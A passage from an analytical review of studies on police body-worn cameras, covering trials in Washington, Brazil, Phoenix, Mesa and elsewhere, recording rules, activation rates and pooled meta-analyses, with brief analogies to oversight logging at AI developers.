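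Washington may also be unusual because its police department had already reformed. The Justice Department found a pattern of excessive force there in the late 1990s, and in 2001 the city agreed to reforms under federal oversight that lasted until 2008. A later audit found the reforms still in place. Cameras might therefore do more in a department with worse habits. Each of the seven districts amounts to a small trial, and the effects were small and insignificant in all of them, even though their starting rates differed a lot. But the same department ran all seven under the same rules, so comparing them can't show what would happen in a department that had never reformed.

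A third possibility is contamination, meaning that the cameras also restrained officers who weren't wearing them. Only officers without cameras attended about a third of calls, only officers with cameras attended another third, and mixed groups attended the rest. The researchers reasoned that if cameras had restrained everybody, use of force should have fallen in both groups once the cameras arrived, but it didn't. This check is useful but not conclusive because, like the Rialto complaint figures, it compares one period with another. Some other change in the city could have increased the use of force while the cameras reduced it.

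People in Washington also film the police on their phones, and fixed security cameras are common, so officers may already have behaved as though someone might be filming. The researchers tested this by looking at force at night, when fewer other cameras can see what happens, and again found no significant effect. However, the interval for night-time force includes reductions of up to 34%, so the result doesn't rule out this explanation.

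They were more confident that officers had used the cameras. On 98% of days in 2016, the department collected on average at least one video for each call that an officer with a camera attended. But this measure compares daily totals, so an officer who made four videos on a quiet afternoon could offset a colleague who recorded nothing during a fight. A good total therefore doesn't prove that officers filmed the most important encounters.

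Finally, the police count force from officers' own reports. An officer who knows that video exists may report a shove they would otherwise have left out, which would raise the count even if officers used no more force than before. The researchers foresaw this and expected that cameras might reduce serious force, which is hard to leave out of a report, while increasing reports of minor force. The estimates for both kinds went up, but not significantly, and the interval for serious force is too wide to settle the question.

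The trial also does not show how much the effect of cameras depends on what a department does with the footage. The researchers raised the chance of being recorded by varying who wore a camera, but they left the department to decide how often supervisors watched the video and what happened to officers who broke the rules on film. If few officers expected anyone to watch, deterrence theory would predict a result near zero.

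### Santa Catarina, Brazil

A 2018 trial in southern Brazil, described in *De-escalation technology* (Barbosa, Fetzer and colleagues, 2022), had a very different result. It took place in five precincts of the Military Police of Santa Catarina, which despite its name does ordinary patrol work and answers emergency calls. The researchers gave cameras to 150 officers and none to 295. They then compared dispatches, meaning the separate events that police went to, according to whether at least one officer there was supposed to be wearing a camera. On the days with cameras, this was true of about 58% of 13,274 dispatches.

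Police used force 61% less often at the dispatches with a camera. An index of bad encounters, which combines force with handcuffing, arrests and charges such as disobedience or resisting the police, fell by 47%. Charges against citizens fell by 28% and handcuffing or arrest by 6%, but neither change was statistically significant on its own.

Police reports also changed. When a camera was present, officers sent about 9% more cases to the Civil Police, who investigate crimes, and recorded a victim 20% more often. They were also 69% more likely to record an event as domestic violence. The researchers describe this as more accurate reporting, which is plausible because an officer who knows that a video exists can less easily dismiss a difficult case as nothing to report. However, they had no access to the footage to check the reports against, so they could show only that the reports became fuller.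 If officers with cameras also reported force more fully, the real reduction in force was greater than 61%.

The benefit came entirely from calls that police had rated low risk beforehand, with no weapon, serious injury or suspect at the scene. At high-risk calls, the cameras made no detectable difference to how police and citizens treated each other. Cameras may stop an argument from becoming a fight but have little effect once a fight has started.

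The effects appeared only when the officer wearing the camera held the lowest rank. Higher-ranking officers recorded about a quarter fewer of their dispatches. Barbosa and colleagues suggest that junior officers have careers to protect, and that a camera lets them keep watch on their superiors.

The effect is surprisingly large given that only 24% of the dispatches with a camera present produced any video. The rule required officers to film every interaction with a citizen, with few exceptions, but some dispatches involved no interaction. Perhaps the recorded dispatches included most of the encounters that might have turned violent. Otherwise, the presence of a camera must have restrained people even when it was not recording, which would favour self-awareness over deterrence as the explanation.

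On two randomly chosen days a week, no officers wore cameras. The reduction in force disappeared on those days, while the fuller reporting continued. This counts against the suggestion from Rialto that officers stay restrained on shifts without cameras. But the test included only about 4,400 dispatches, so it could have missed a modest carry-over of restraint.

Santa Catarina's homicide rate was about three times that of the United States, and the cameras had their largest effects in neighbourhoods where police had recently used more force. Santa Catarina's officers may have had more room to improve than Washington's, whose department had already had years of federal oversight. The trial also ran for only fourteen weeks, half as long as Washington's, so its results can't show whether the improvement would last once the cameras became routine.

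Barbosa and colleagues doubt that the setting is the main reason for the difference. When they re-analysed their own data with the coarser methods of earlier trials, comparing whole shifts or officers instead of single dispatches, much or all of the effect vanished.

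## Activation records: what happens when officers choose when to record

In Santa Catarina, police used much less force when a camera was present, although only 24% of those dispatches produced any video. In Washington, officers with cameras uploaded hundreds of videos a year each, and force did not measurably change. Both results fit poorly with a popular explanation of the mixed evidence, that cameras reduce force when officers have to switch them on but not when officers can choose. That explanation comes mainly from the ten trials that randomised shifts. In those trials, cameras made almost no difference to force on average, but results varied a lot between sites.

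### Ten sites sorted by compliance

In all ten trials, officers on camera shifts were supposed to start recording every encounter as soon as they got out of the car, tell people they were on camera, and keep filming until the situation was stable or they had someone in custody. On comparison shifts they were not supposed to carry cameras. Several departments told the researchers that they let officers decide for themselves when to record anyway. At some sites, Ariel and colleagues also checked the data that cameras store automatically. They counted it as a breach if a camera recorded even a minute on a comparison shift, or recorded nothing during a whole camera shift.

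They then sorted the sites by how well officers had followed the rule and calculated the effect of cameras for each group. As before, a positive *d* means more force on camera shifts.

| Camera shifts | Comparison shifts | Sites | Officers | *d* | 95% interval | Force on camera shifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officers followed the rule | Officers followed the rule | 3 | 160 | −0.346 | −0.614 to −0.077 | 37% lower |
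| Officers chose when to record | Officers followed the rule | 3 | 315 | 0.392 | 0.136 to 0.647 | 71% higher |
| Officers chose when to record | Officers chose when to record | 4 | 1,647 | 0.009 | −0.127 to 0.146 | No detectable change |

(The paper's abstract gives four sites for the middle row, which would make eleven in total. Its main text and its list of sites both give three.)

The 37% reduction and the 71% increase nearly cancel out. Most of the officers worked at the four sites where the rule broke down altogether. Officers there could use cameras on either kind of shift, so the trials had little difference in camera use to compare. The average effect across the ten trials could therefore be close to zero even if cameras had large effects in some places.

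But the lottery decided only which shifts had cameras. Nobody randomly assigned departments to follow the rule or ignore it, so the comparison between groups of sites is observational, and it involves very few sites. Even if compliance were unrelated to the results, there would be a one in 20 chance that force fell further at each of the three compliant sites than at any of the three where officers chose when to record on camera shifts. Two of the compliant sites had only 22 and 23 officers. Their listed local population, number of shifts and officer-hours are also identical, so they may be parts of one police force.

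Ariel and colleagues planned this analysis and its criteria in advance, which makes it more credible than a search through the data for a pattern. But they had no compliance data when they first published the main results, so they already knew where force had risen when they sorted the sites. The check on camera shifts was also lenient. One minute of video was enough to pass, so a site could look compliant without filming most of its encounters.

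### Two readings of the same result

Force rose by 71% at the sites where officers chose when to record, and the researchers think that discretion itself caused the increase. They reason that if the camera is running from the start and everyone knows it, officer and suspect both have a reason to think before they act. Officers who can choose tend to start recording once an encounter is already going wrong, and the researchers suggest that this may provoke the suspect further. They also compare an unused camera to a pill that the patient hasn't taken, but that comparison could only explain why force didn't fall, so an explanation like provocation is still needed for the increase.

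Officers may start recording because an encounter is turning violent, but that can't by itself explain the increase in force. The researchers compared whole shifts rather than recorded and unrecorded encounters, and chance should give camera shifts and comparison shifts about the same number of encounters that were going to turn violent anyway. Selective recording could lead officers to report force more fully, but video should also have had that effect at the compliant sites, where reported force fell.

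On the other reading, compliance with a recording rule is a sign that a department enforces its rules. A department that gets its officers to comply probably supervises them closely in other ways too. Close supervision would restrain officers on every shift, so it would explain little of the difference between shifts with and without cameras. But it could make the cameras more effective, because officers would expect a sergeant to watch the video and act on it. On this reading, an AI developer that adopted a strict logging rule without the enforcement could not expect the same benefit. The ten trials can't distinguish between these readings.

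The researchers also measured force per arrest, which can mislead if cameras change the number of arrests. If officers use force 40 times in 400 arrests without cameras and 40 times in 500 arrests with them, the rate falls by 20% even though they used force just as often. The rule also combined recording with a spoken warning, so the trials can't show which of the two mattered. The sticker experiment that Police1 described gives some reason to doubt that making a camera more obvious is enough, though officers in that trial reported their own use of force and nobody checked their reports against the footage.

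Martain, Harinam and Ariel (2021) concede in *Linking body worn camera activation with complaints* that there was limited evidence that cameras work only if officers activate them. The concession is notable because Ariel led the ten trials. The idea remains plausible, and a later pooled review gives it some support, but six small or medium-sized trials are not enough to settle it.

### Rules in Mesa and Phoenix

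The police department in Mesa, Arizona, tried two recording rules with the same officers. From November 2012, 50 officers wore cameras. Half had volunteered, and half were chosen at random from those who hadn't. Ready and Young (2015), in *The impact of on-officer video cameras on police–citizen contacts*, compared them with 50 similar officers without cameras. Until late April 2013, officers with cameras had to make every effort to record calls and contacts with the public when practical. After that, they could record when they thought it appropriate.

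Young told Arizona legislators that officers whom the department had ordered to wear a camera were three times as likely as volunteers to stop recording once it became discretionary (ASU News, *ASU criminology professor briefs lawmakers on impact of police officer-worn video cameras*, 2015). The department was therefore more likely to lose footage from the officers who had been least keen on cameras. Some of them may have had conduct to hide, and others may just have disliked the extra work. Ready told the Arizona public radio station KJZZ (2016) that officers also did not always switch on their cameras when recording was mandatory.

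Ready and Young also found that the odds of an arrest were about 42% higher in the months when officers had discretion over recording. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the figure includes contacts by officers without cameras, whom the recording rule did not affect, and because the two periods fell at different times of year.

Their comparison between officers with and without cameras is more informative. After they adjusted for the circumstances, the odds of a stop-and-frisk were about half as high with a camera, and the odds of a citation were 85% higher. The researchers think officers issued more citations because they feared a reprimand if video showed them ignoring an offence. If so, a camera can make officers less lenient as well as less intrusive.

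A later policy document, Mesa Police Department's *On-Officer Body Camera Program* (2017), shows that the camera's buffer saved pictures but no sound. If an officer pressed the button late, the video might show who threw the first punch but not what anyone had said to provoke it.

The Phoenix police department at first required officers to start recording when they made contact with someone. A stricter rule, which it announced in August 2017 and put into effect in February 2018, required them to start when they set out for a call. Katz and Huff (2022), in *The Achilles Heel of Police Body-Worn Cameras*, studied 146,601 incidents in Phoenix between May 2017 and November 2018. According to a summary of the study, *Departmental policies key to police officers' decisions to activate body-worn cameras* (2022), officers recorded 40% of incidents under the original rule and 73% under the stricter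 one.

The summary also reports that the change raised activation by 315% after the announcement and 295% once the rule took effect. These must be changes in the odds, since a 315% rise from 40% would put activation above 100%. At 40%, the odds of recording are 2 to 3, and at 73% they are about four times as high.

An earlier trigger lets officers press the button while driving to a call, before they arrive at a fight and may have no time to do it. But most of the rise came after the rule was announced, months before it took effect. Officers may have adopted it early, or managers may have started paying more attention. The department had also issued the cameras only in May 2017, so the 40% seems to come largely from officers' first three months of wearing them.

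Activation rates can change a lot without a new rule. Martain and colleagues cite a study in Anaheim, California, where activation rose from 3% to 54% over six months with no audits or reminders. They also cite an earlier Phoenix pilot in which it fell from 42% to 13% by the following year. These examples support Katz and Huff's warning against treating their own result as causal. Katz told Hahne (2022) that officers were recording about 90% of incidents by May 2022 (*Study shows policy is largest factor for police camera participation*).

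Phoenix supervisors check compliance by inspecting one randomly chosen video a week from each officer with a camera, according to CrimeSolutions. They can find videos that start too late this way, but not encounters that nobody filmed. To find those, the department must compare its videos with a list that officers don't control, such as the dispatcher's record of calls. An outsider checking an AI developer's log of decisions would face the same problem and would need a separate list, such as the dates when models went into use.

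### Which encounters go unrecorded

In *To activate, or not to activate?*, Oglesby-Neal, Peterson and Lawrence (2024) examined more than a million officer-events in Milwaukee, counting each officer's part in a call or activity as one event. The 1,052 officers recorded 41.5% of the events that began with a call for service and 44.1% of those they started themselves.

Some of these events probably involved no contact with the public, for instance when an officer arrived after colleagues had finished, so these percentages don't mean that officers broke the rules more than half the time. But the recordings are a skewed sample of police work. Officers were more likely to record crimes against people than other calls, and traffic stops more than other activities they began themselves. They also recorded more often when an event ended in a warning, a citation, a detention or an arrest. A stop that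 led to no official action was less likely to be recorded, though the person stopped might still have a grievance and little other evidence to support it.

As in Washington, a high overall total can hide large gaps. Queensland, Australia, had a blanket rule that required recording. Martain and colleagues counted 1.72 million activations there in 2018 against 2.07 million attendances at calls, a ratio of 83%. Yet 220 officers attended 35,036 calls and never recorded anything. Officers who recorded more had slightly fewer complaints, but the relationship across the whole force was very weak, so low activation was a poor way to identify officers who attract complaints.

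Researchers have predicted activation better from an officer's job than from personal characteristics. *High-Stakes Administrative Discretion* (Adams, Mourtgos and Mastracci) found that an officer's job in the department strongly predicted how often they recorded. *An Officer-Level Examination of the Prevalence and Correlates of Police Body-Worn Camera* (Huff, White and colleagues, 2024) followed 149 officers who recorded between 0% and 88% of their calls, and found that personal characteristics and job performance explained little of the difference. But in Phoenix, male officers recorded 70% of incidents and female officers 59%, a gap that surprised Katz. Activation rates there also differed between precincts, perhaps because officers copy their colleagues.

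None of this shows whether officers leave their cameras off to hide misconduct. They may forget, lack time, or have a faulty camera. The most direct evidence comes from Rocinha, a large favela in Rio de Janeiro, where Magaloni, Melo and Robles randomly assigned cameras to police shifts for a year (*Warriors and Vigilantes as Police Officers*, 2023). A rule required officers to record their encounters, but they failed to record about half of those they registered. Officers who said in a survey that they had injured someone in the past year recorded less than their colleagues, while those who reported more abuse from residents recorded more.

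One would expect this if officers used cameras for protection and avoided them when video might incriminate them, but it is still a correlation. For instance, Rocinha's tactical units fight armed drug traffickers, so their officers may injure more people and also have less chance to turn on their cameras.

Officers in Rocinha could also avoid recording without breaking the rule by avoiding encounters. On camera shifts, stop-and-searches and other proactive work fell by 39%, responses to calls from the operations centre by 43%, and responses to requests for help in the street by 60%. There was no such decline on shifts where officers generally switched their cameras on, so the researchers think that officers stayed away from people to avoid filming them. That comparison is not random, since inactive officers had little to record. But the overall drop was measured using the random assignment,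 and it is the clearest case of over-deterrence in any of these trials.

The researchers also assigned cameras to supervisors at random. When supervisors wore them, officers did more police work and recorded more of it. Only 30% of officers had said that anyone frequently checked their camera use in the field, so wearing a camera may have given supervisors a new reason to check.

### Estimating the effect of recording itself

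The best attempt to measure the effect of recording an encounter, as distinct from carrying a camera, also took place in Phoenix. Huff, Katz and Hedberg (2020), in *A randomized controlled trial of the impact of body-worn camera activation*, could not simply compare recorded incidents with unrecorded ones, because officers recorded violent incidents more often. They used an instrumental variable instead. This method takes something decided by chance, in this case who was assigned a camera, and uses it to estimate the effect of something people chose, in this case whether to record. In its simplest form:

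*effect of recording = effect of being assigned a camera ÷ difference in recording rates*

Suppose officers without cameras receive 10 complaints per 10,000 incidents, while officers with cameras receive 8 and record 40% of incidents. If cameras have no effect while they are off, the whole reduction of two complaints comes from the 4,000 recorded incidents. Recording therefore prevents five complaints per 10,000 recorded incidents (2 ÷ 0.4).

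In Phoenix, this kind of analysis linked recording to fewer complaints, slightly more arrests and more use of force. At face value, recording made officers more violent, or at least led to more reports of violence. Supervisors completed the force reports, so officers' willingness to report is a less likely explanation for the increase than in most trials.

The result is doubtful because the method assumes that a camera affects an encounter only if it is recording. Rocinha is a counterexample, because officers there changed their behaviour to avoid recording. In Santa Catarina, cameras also seem to have restrained people at dispatches that produced no video. If cameras that are not recording have effects, the formula wrongly counts them as effects of recording.

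The choice of who wore a camera was also less random than the word "randomised" suggests. The researchers asked 144 randomly chosen officers to wear one, and 97 refused. The department later required another 35 randomly chosen officers to wear cameras. According to CrimeSolutions, more than half of the camera wearers in the final analysis were volunteers (47, compared with 34 who were required to wear one). Among the volunteers alone, recording had no significant link with force or complaints.

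Being assigned a camera also had no significant relationship with arrests or complaints. Dividing an estimate by the recording rate makes it larger but increases the uncertainty in about the same proportion, so it shouldn't make an insignificant result significant. The researchers used a more elaborate model that also accounted for the type of incident and whether the officer had volunteered. Their significant results for arrests and complaints probably depend as much on that model as on the random assignment of cameras. The trial is therefore weak evidence that recording increases force, and its finding on complaints needs similar caution.

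An earlier pilot in one Phoenix precinct used the same general method and estimated a much larger effect, a 96% reduction in complaints when officers used their cameras. Officers recorded only about 32% of incidents, so the calculation scaled up a smaller difference between two patrol areas. The researchers hadn't chosen the areas at random, and the calculation would also have scaled up any other difference between them.

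### Cameras that start automatically

One way to limit officers' discretion over recording is to have cameras start automatically. In 2017 Police Magazine reported on Signal Sidearm, a wireless sensor that alerts Axon body cameras when an officer draws a gun. In *Hands Off*, a Princeton University senior thesis, Moreno (2026) used the spread of this sensor to study what happens when officers lose some control over recording. Departments with automatic activation used force 36% to 44% less, while ordinary cameras had no significant effect. Arrests didn't change, which suggests the drop wasn't simply due to officers doing less police work.

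The thesis uses a staggered difference-in-differences design, which compares departments that adopted the sensor at different times. Suppose force falls from 10 to 6 incidents per 1,000 encounters in a department that installs the sensor, and from 10 to 9 over the same period in departments that haven't. The estimated effect is a reduction of 3, because, judging by the other departments, force would have fallen by 1 anyway. This calculation removes permanent differences between departments, but it can't separate the sensor's effect from the effects of other changes made at the same time. A department that buys the sensor may also have a new chief, or may be tightening its supervision after a scandal.

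Something else does seem to have changed. Departments with automatic activation uploaded 52% to 95% more videos per encounter. If a department had been recording 40% of its encounters, a 52% increase would add about 21 recorded encounters in every 100. Officers don't draw their guns nearly that often. Ready told KJZZ that police use force of any kind in only about 1% of encounters. One drawn gun might start several cameras, but that could hardly explain the increase. These departments may also have installed other triggers or enforced their recording rules more strictly, or officers may have started pressing the button more often themselves. In that case, the thesis measures the effect of a wider change in how departments used cameras, and the holster sensor may account for only part of that effect.

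It is similarly unclear whether holster sensors could explain such a large reduction in force. Police use most force with their hands, and a holster sensor doesn't directly affect those encounters. It could affect them indirectly if officers never knew whether a colleague was about to draw a gun and trigger a recording. Some departments also count pointing a gun at someone as a use of force, and an officer might well hesitate to do that if it always produced a video.

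Moreno argues that earlier studies failed to measure whether officers complied with activation rules. Many did, but the Phoenix trial matched camera data to individual incidents, and the ten-site analysis made at least a rough check. The thesis contributes a source of variation in recording that individual officers don't choose. As an undergraduate's final-year project, it deserves less weight than a large randomised trial, but it appears to be the only study of whether automatic triggers change how officers behave. Automatic activation is still rare, so few departments are available for another study.

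The estimate is close to the 37% reduction at Ariel's compliant sites, and both are consistent with cameras having less effect when officers choose when to record. Both may also be biased in the same way, if departments that invest in reliable recording tend to do more with the footage. A trial that randomly assigned holster sensors within one department, without changing supervision, would test the effect of automatic activation itself.

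Even a reliable holster sensor starts the camera only when an officer draws the gun. An officer who chokes someone without drawing it still decides whether to record, unless another trigger applies. Automatic logging at an AI developer would have a similar gap, because an entry created at deployment would not record an earlier decision to cut the safety tests short.

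## Natural experiments in whole police forces

Police departments bought cameras at different times, and large forces usually equipped some districts before others. Researchers have used these delays as natural experiments, comparing changes in use of force, arrests or deaths in places that have cameras with changes in places that don't have them yet. Moreno used this design, called staggered difference-in-differences, to study holster sensors.

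The method assumes that early and late adopters would have followed similar trends without cameras. Researchers can check whether the trends matched before the cameras arrived, but they cannot observe how early adopters' trends would have continued without them.

Comparing departments, however, largely avoids the contamination that affects trials inside one department. It also captures department-wide changes, such as when sergeants use the footage to train everyone, which those trials miss because the changes affect officers both with and without cameras. It can also cover departments that would never have agreed to a trial.

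The standard calculation can go wrong when the effect of cameras grows over time, because some of the places it uses for comparison already have cameras. Suppose East district gets cameras in 2015, and its uses of force fall from 90 in 2016 to 80 in 2018 as the effect builds. West district gets cameras in 2017, and its uses of force fall from 100 to 90 over the same period. Both fell by 10, so comparing them suggests that West's cameras did nothing. Newer methods avoid this by comparing new adopters only with places that have no cameras yet.

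### Arrests in 697 American agencies

*Body-worn cameras, police arrests, and bureaucratic discretion* (Headley, Baker and Kang, 2025) covers 697 local police agencies from 2008 to 2019. After agencies adopted cameras, arrests of Black people fell by about 5.5%, while arrests of White people did not change significantly. The fall was concentrated in alcohol-related cases, where officers have a lot of choice about whether to arrest, and did not extend to violent or property crimes. Arrests of White people for weapon offences rose by 7.7%, which Headley and colleagues link to the use of video as evidence.

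This pattern suggests that officers with cameras made fewer arrests they would have struggled to justify. But arrest counts can't show which arrests officers stopped making, and some may have been reasonable. A significant fall for one group and an insignificant change for the other also don't prove that cameras affected the two groups differently.

*Body-worn cameras, police arrests, and racial disparities* (2023), an earlier draft by the same researchers, covered 3,360 agencies from 2007 to 2016 and reported that total arrests fell but the Black share of arrests did not change significantly. The two results could both be correct. If 30 of every 100 people arrested are Black, a 5.5% fall in their arrests, with other arrests unchanged, lowers the Black share only from 30% to 28.8%, which a study could easily miss. Most of the agencies in the draft that adopted cameras also bought them in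 2014 or later, which left little time to observe an effect.

### Deaths across the United States

Police killings are too rare for most trials to study, but national data include enough of them to analyze. In *Essays in Personnel Economics of Policing* (2021), Taeho Kim compared agencies that adopted cameras between January 2014 and June 2015 with agencies that adopted them more than a year later. He estimated that cameras reduced killings by 58%. In a city of a million people, that would mean fewer than two killings a year instead of about four.

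Kim argues that the timing of adoption was nearly accidental. Buying cameras took about 18 months, with unpredictable delays over money and policy, so a chief could hardly time their arrival to follow a bad month. He also checked purchase orders and found no jump in spending on police training when the cameras arrived. However, his main model gives each agency its own trend. Without those trends, killings rise slightly before adoption and then drop. If departments decided to buy cameras during an unusually bad period, killings might have fallen even without them.

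Kim's estimate has also changed a lot between versions. A 2020 draft, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Are body cameras effective for constraining police after all?* (2020), put the reduction at 43%. *Body-Worn Cameras and Racial Disparities in Police Violence* (Fagundes, Monteiro and colleagues, 2025) cites a version with a 22% reduction that was not statistically significant. The published article, *Facilitating police reform* (Kim, 2025), analysed 593 agencies and found that killings fell in regions where they had been more common and in agencies with stricter activation rules, with no measurable change elsewhere. It found no significant trade-off in arrests or crime.

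The result on activation rules fits the pattern in Ariel's ten trials, but it has the same weakness, since agencies choose their own rules.

Joel Miller and Vijay Chillar compared 1,346 agencies that acquired cameras between 2013 and 2016 with 1,030 that probably never did. According to CrimeSolutions, in two of their three main analyses, cameras were associated with significantly fewer deaths in encounters with police. The third analysis, which matched agencies on features such as size, local poverty and earlier deaths, showed no significant difference. This calls for caution because matching should remove some of the differences between departments that buy cameras and those that don't.

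Kim (2021) studied less serious force using reports from across New Jersey. After departments adopted cameras, recorded force fell by 20% and injuries to members of the public by 42%. If cameras led officers to report force more fully, the real fall would be larger than the recorded one. New Jersey is wealthy, though, and may not represent the rest of the country.

### Complaints in Chicago

Chicago gave cameras to patrol officers in its 22 police districts between June 2016 and December 2017. *Body-Worn Cameras and Adjudication of Citizen Complaints of Police Misconduct* (Çubukçu, Sahin and colleagues, 2021) used this rollout to study 2,117 complaints, mostly about matters such as excessive force and verbal abuse. The study measured how investigators decided complaints, not how often officers used force.

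Before cameras, investigators sustained 15.4% of these complaints, meaning they found enough evidence to justify discipline. Cameras raised that share by 9.9 percentage points, or nearly two-thirds. In the deterrence formula, this corresponds to a higher chance of a sanction once somebody reviews an incident. Investigators had also been more likely to dismiss cases for lack of evidence when the complainant was Black rather than White, and that gap largely disappeared after cameras were introduced.

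The size of the effect is uncertain. The complaint data run to 2020, but every district had cameras after December 2017, so the later years offer no clean comparison. The city also replaced its complaints agency during the study. If people with weak cases stopped complaining once they knew there was video, investigators would sustain a larger share of complaints even if they judged each case as before.

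Footage can also influence people outside the police. Harrington studied the spread of cameras in North Carolina and found that they reduced racial disparities in incarceration by 14%. Little of this reduction came from arrests, and about a quarter came from prosecutors learning from the footage. Prosecutors with more exposure to cameras saw the police as more biased and less reliable. A trial that measures only what officers do on the street would miss these effects on prosecutors.

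### São Paulo's continuous recording

The military police of São Paulo state are the largest police force in Brazil, with about 80,000 officers. In 2019, police killed 867 people in the state, about a fifth of all intentional deaths there. After two pilots, the force began a large camera programme in June 2021. The cameras recorded throughout each shift, so officers had little discretion over when to record. Supervisors had to review their subordinates' footage regularly.

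Fagundes and colleagues studied the São Paulo metropolitan area, where some units received cameras in June 2021, February 2022 or April 2022, while others waited until August 2022. Every street officer in a unit got a camera at the same time, so no unit mixed officers with and without cameras. They estimate that cameras reduced killings by 51.8%, which would amount to about 183 fewer deaths a year if every unit in the area had cameras.

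The table gives their estimates under the newer method and the standard one, with 95% intervals calculated from their standard errors. Killings can't fall by more than 100%, so the intervals stop there.

| Data | Newer method | Standard method |
|---|---|---|
| Two-month periods (main analysis) | −52% (−100% to −2%) | −41% (−65% to −17%) |
| Single months | −36% (−100% to +31%) | −41% (−64% to −18%) |
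| Two-month periods, without incidents within 500 m of a boundary | −38% (−94% to +17%) | −34% (−60% to −8%) |

The last row addresses the concern that officers shifted incidents near a boundary into a neighbouring area without cameras. Every estimate is negative, so a reduction is likely, but the evidence for the exact figure of 52% is weak. The standard method gives narrower intervals, but it is the one that can give wrong estimates when effects grow over time.

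Headquarters sent cameras first to units with more killings, where numbers might have fallen back anyway. It had fixed the list about eight months earlier, so commanders couldn't volunteer after a sudden rise in killings. Just before the cameras arrived, killings were rising slightly in the areas due to get them, relative to those that had to wait. The estimate understates the cameras' effect if that rise would have continued, and overstates it if the rise was a temporary peak.

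Killings of Black people fell by 71.8%, and the researchers attribute the entire reduction to this group. That claim is too strong, because the estimate for White people is a fall of about 25%, and it is so uncertain that the percentage fall could be as large as the one for Black people.

Unlike in Rocinha, officers did not seem to withdraw from their work. Recorded incidents rose by 12.6%, reports of domestic violence roughly doubled, and arrests did not change. Continuous recording removes one reason to avoid people, since the camera runs anyway, but an officer could still avoid situations that might look bad on video. The units received continuous recording and close supervision together, so the study can't show how much each contributed.

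Other evaluations found similar or larger effects. NEV-USP (2024), the violence research centre at the University of São Paulo, cites an earlier estimate by some of the same researchers of 57% fewer deaths than in areas without cameras. Insper's *Mortes por ação policial caem após instalação de câmera corporal* (2022) describes a separate study, which found that battalions with cameras went from just over one fatal incident a month to just under 0.2, with no change in other battalions.

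### São Paulo after 2022

Killings by on-duty military police in São Paulo state fell by 60.7% between 2020 and 2022 and then rose by 153.5% between 2022 and 2024, according to the Fórum Brasileiro de Segurança Pública's *As câmeras corporais na Polícia Militar do Estado de São Paulo* (2025). The rise returned killings to about their 2020 level.

In 2023, Tarcísio de Freitas became governor, and the state replaced the camera programme with one called Muralha Paulista. A decision by Brazil's Supreme Court, *SL 1696 / SP* (2024), describes the new programme's plan to replace the cameras with models that don't record continuously. An officer could start the new cameras, or they could start remotely, either automatically or on someone's instruction. The state argued that this would cost less.

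At least some of the rise in killings probably came before officers wore the new cameras, while they still had continuous recording, so the new recording rule is unlikely to explain all of it. Other figures also suggest a wider change in policing. In 2024, 14 military police officers were murdered on duty, 133% more than in 2022, and a different way of starting cameras would hardly explain that.

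Leadership may also explain part of the earlier success. NEV-USP's policy note cites a 62.7% fall in police killings across the state between 2019 and 2022, with a larger fall where cameras were in use. Killings must therefore have fallen in places without cameras too. Fagundes and colleagues subtract changes that affected all units equally, so leadership can explain the extra fall in units with cameras only if commanders put more pressure on those units.

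Most plausibly, the cameras restrained officers while their superiors were willing to use the footage. Omega Research Foundation's *Police lethality rises in São Paulo amid declining support for Body-Worn Cameras* similarly argues that the earlier results depended partly on how the police supervised camera use and punished misuse. An AI developer could likewise keep its logging software running after a new chief executive stopped anyone from acting on the logs.

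A better test of the recording rule would compare battalions that switched from continuous to triggered recording on different dates under the same governor. The statewide totals don't allow this comparison, because the governor changed for every battalion at once.

### Why national totals settle little

National totals have the same problem on a larger scale. Suppose police in a country kill 1,000 people a year, and more gun violence would raise that to 1,300 without cameras. If cameras prevent 15% of those deaths, the total still rises to 1,105. The total could also reach 1,105 if cameras had no effect and gun violence rose less. A rise in killings after cameras spread therefore doesn't show whether cameras work.

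Totals can also rise because people count deaths more completely. Kim notes that the count in one American database rises steeply until 2013, largely because its compilers had to gather the earlier cases years later, so he began his analysis in 2013. From then until 2019, the national total was fairly flat, while killings fell among the agencies in his data that had adopted cameras.

A flat or rising national total of police killings makes very large effects from cameras less plausible. If agencies responsible for 80% of killings adopted cameras and cut those killings by 58%, the national total would fall by 46%. To keep the total flat, something else would have to raise the number of killings by 87%. But an effect of 5% or 10% could easily go unnoticed.

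## Pooled reviews and the effect of study design

Most camera trials are too small to detect a 5% or 10% change in force, but pooling their results can help. The main pooled analysis is Lum and colleagues' review for the Campbell Collaboration, an international network that publishes systematic reviews of social policy. They looked for every study up to September 2019 that compared officers with and without cameras and measured behaviour, not attitudes. They found 30, including 20 randomised trials.

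On average, officers with cameras used force 6.8% less, with a 95% interval from a 19.5% fall to a 7.9% rise. They received 16.6% fewer complaints, with an interval from a 30.0% fall to a 0.7% fall. The fall in complaints is only just statistically significant, and the fall in force is not significant. The reviewers also tested whether studies with unfavourable results might be missing, and correcting for this reduced the estimated fall in complaints to 13.8%.

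To combine studies of different lengths and sizes, they used a ratio:

*relative rate = (force after ÷ force before, with cameras) ÷ (force after ÷ force before, without cameras)*

The relative rate compares the change in force among officers with cameras to the change among the others. If force falls from 100 incidents to 72 with cameras and from 100 to 80 without, the relative rate is 0.72 ÷ 0.80 = 0.9, a 10% reduction. The reviewers rejected *d*, the standardised difference from Ariel's ten trials, because, unlike the relative rate, it depends on whether researchers count incidents by day, week or month. In one simulation, the same effect gave a *d* of −0.23 by day, −0.54 by week and −1.45 by month.

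The average effect on use of force is a poor predictor of the effect in any one department, because results differed between sites by much more than chance would explain. Based on that spread, use of force in another department like these could fall by half or rise by about 70%.

### Discretion in the pooled data

Lum and colleagues sorted the studies by how much freedom officers had to decide when to record.

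| Officers' discretion over activation | Studies | Change in force with cameras | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None or low | 12 | −15.8% | −30.7% to +2.3% |
| Moderate | 2 | −59.2% | −84.2% to +5.7% |
| Higher | 8 | +22.1% | −4.0% to +55.4% |

Results for force were better when officers had less discretion, and the overall trend is significant. But all three intervals include no change, so the table doesn't prove that a strict rule reduces force. The moderate group also doesn't fit the pattern, since it has the largest fall in force, although it contains only two studies.

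This finding does not independently confirm Ariel's results from his ten sites, because the review includes those sites. Officers at seven of them chose when to record on camera shifts, so those seven sites probably make up much of the high-discretion group.

The reviewers tested eight characteristics of the studies against four outcomes. Four of the 32 comparisons were significant, though one or two probably would have been by chance alone. They think the result for discretion is more credible because discretion had no significant relationship with complaints, arrests or assaults, and theory didn't predict one for those outcomes. That argument is weak for complaints, which should also fall if limiting discretion makes officers behave better.

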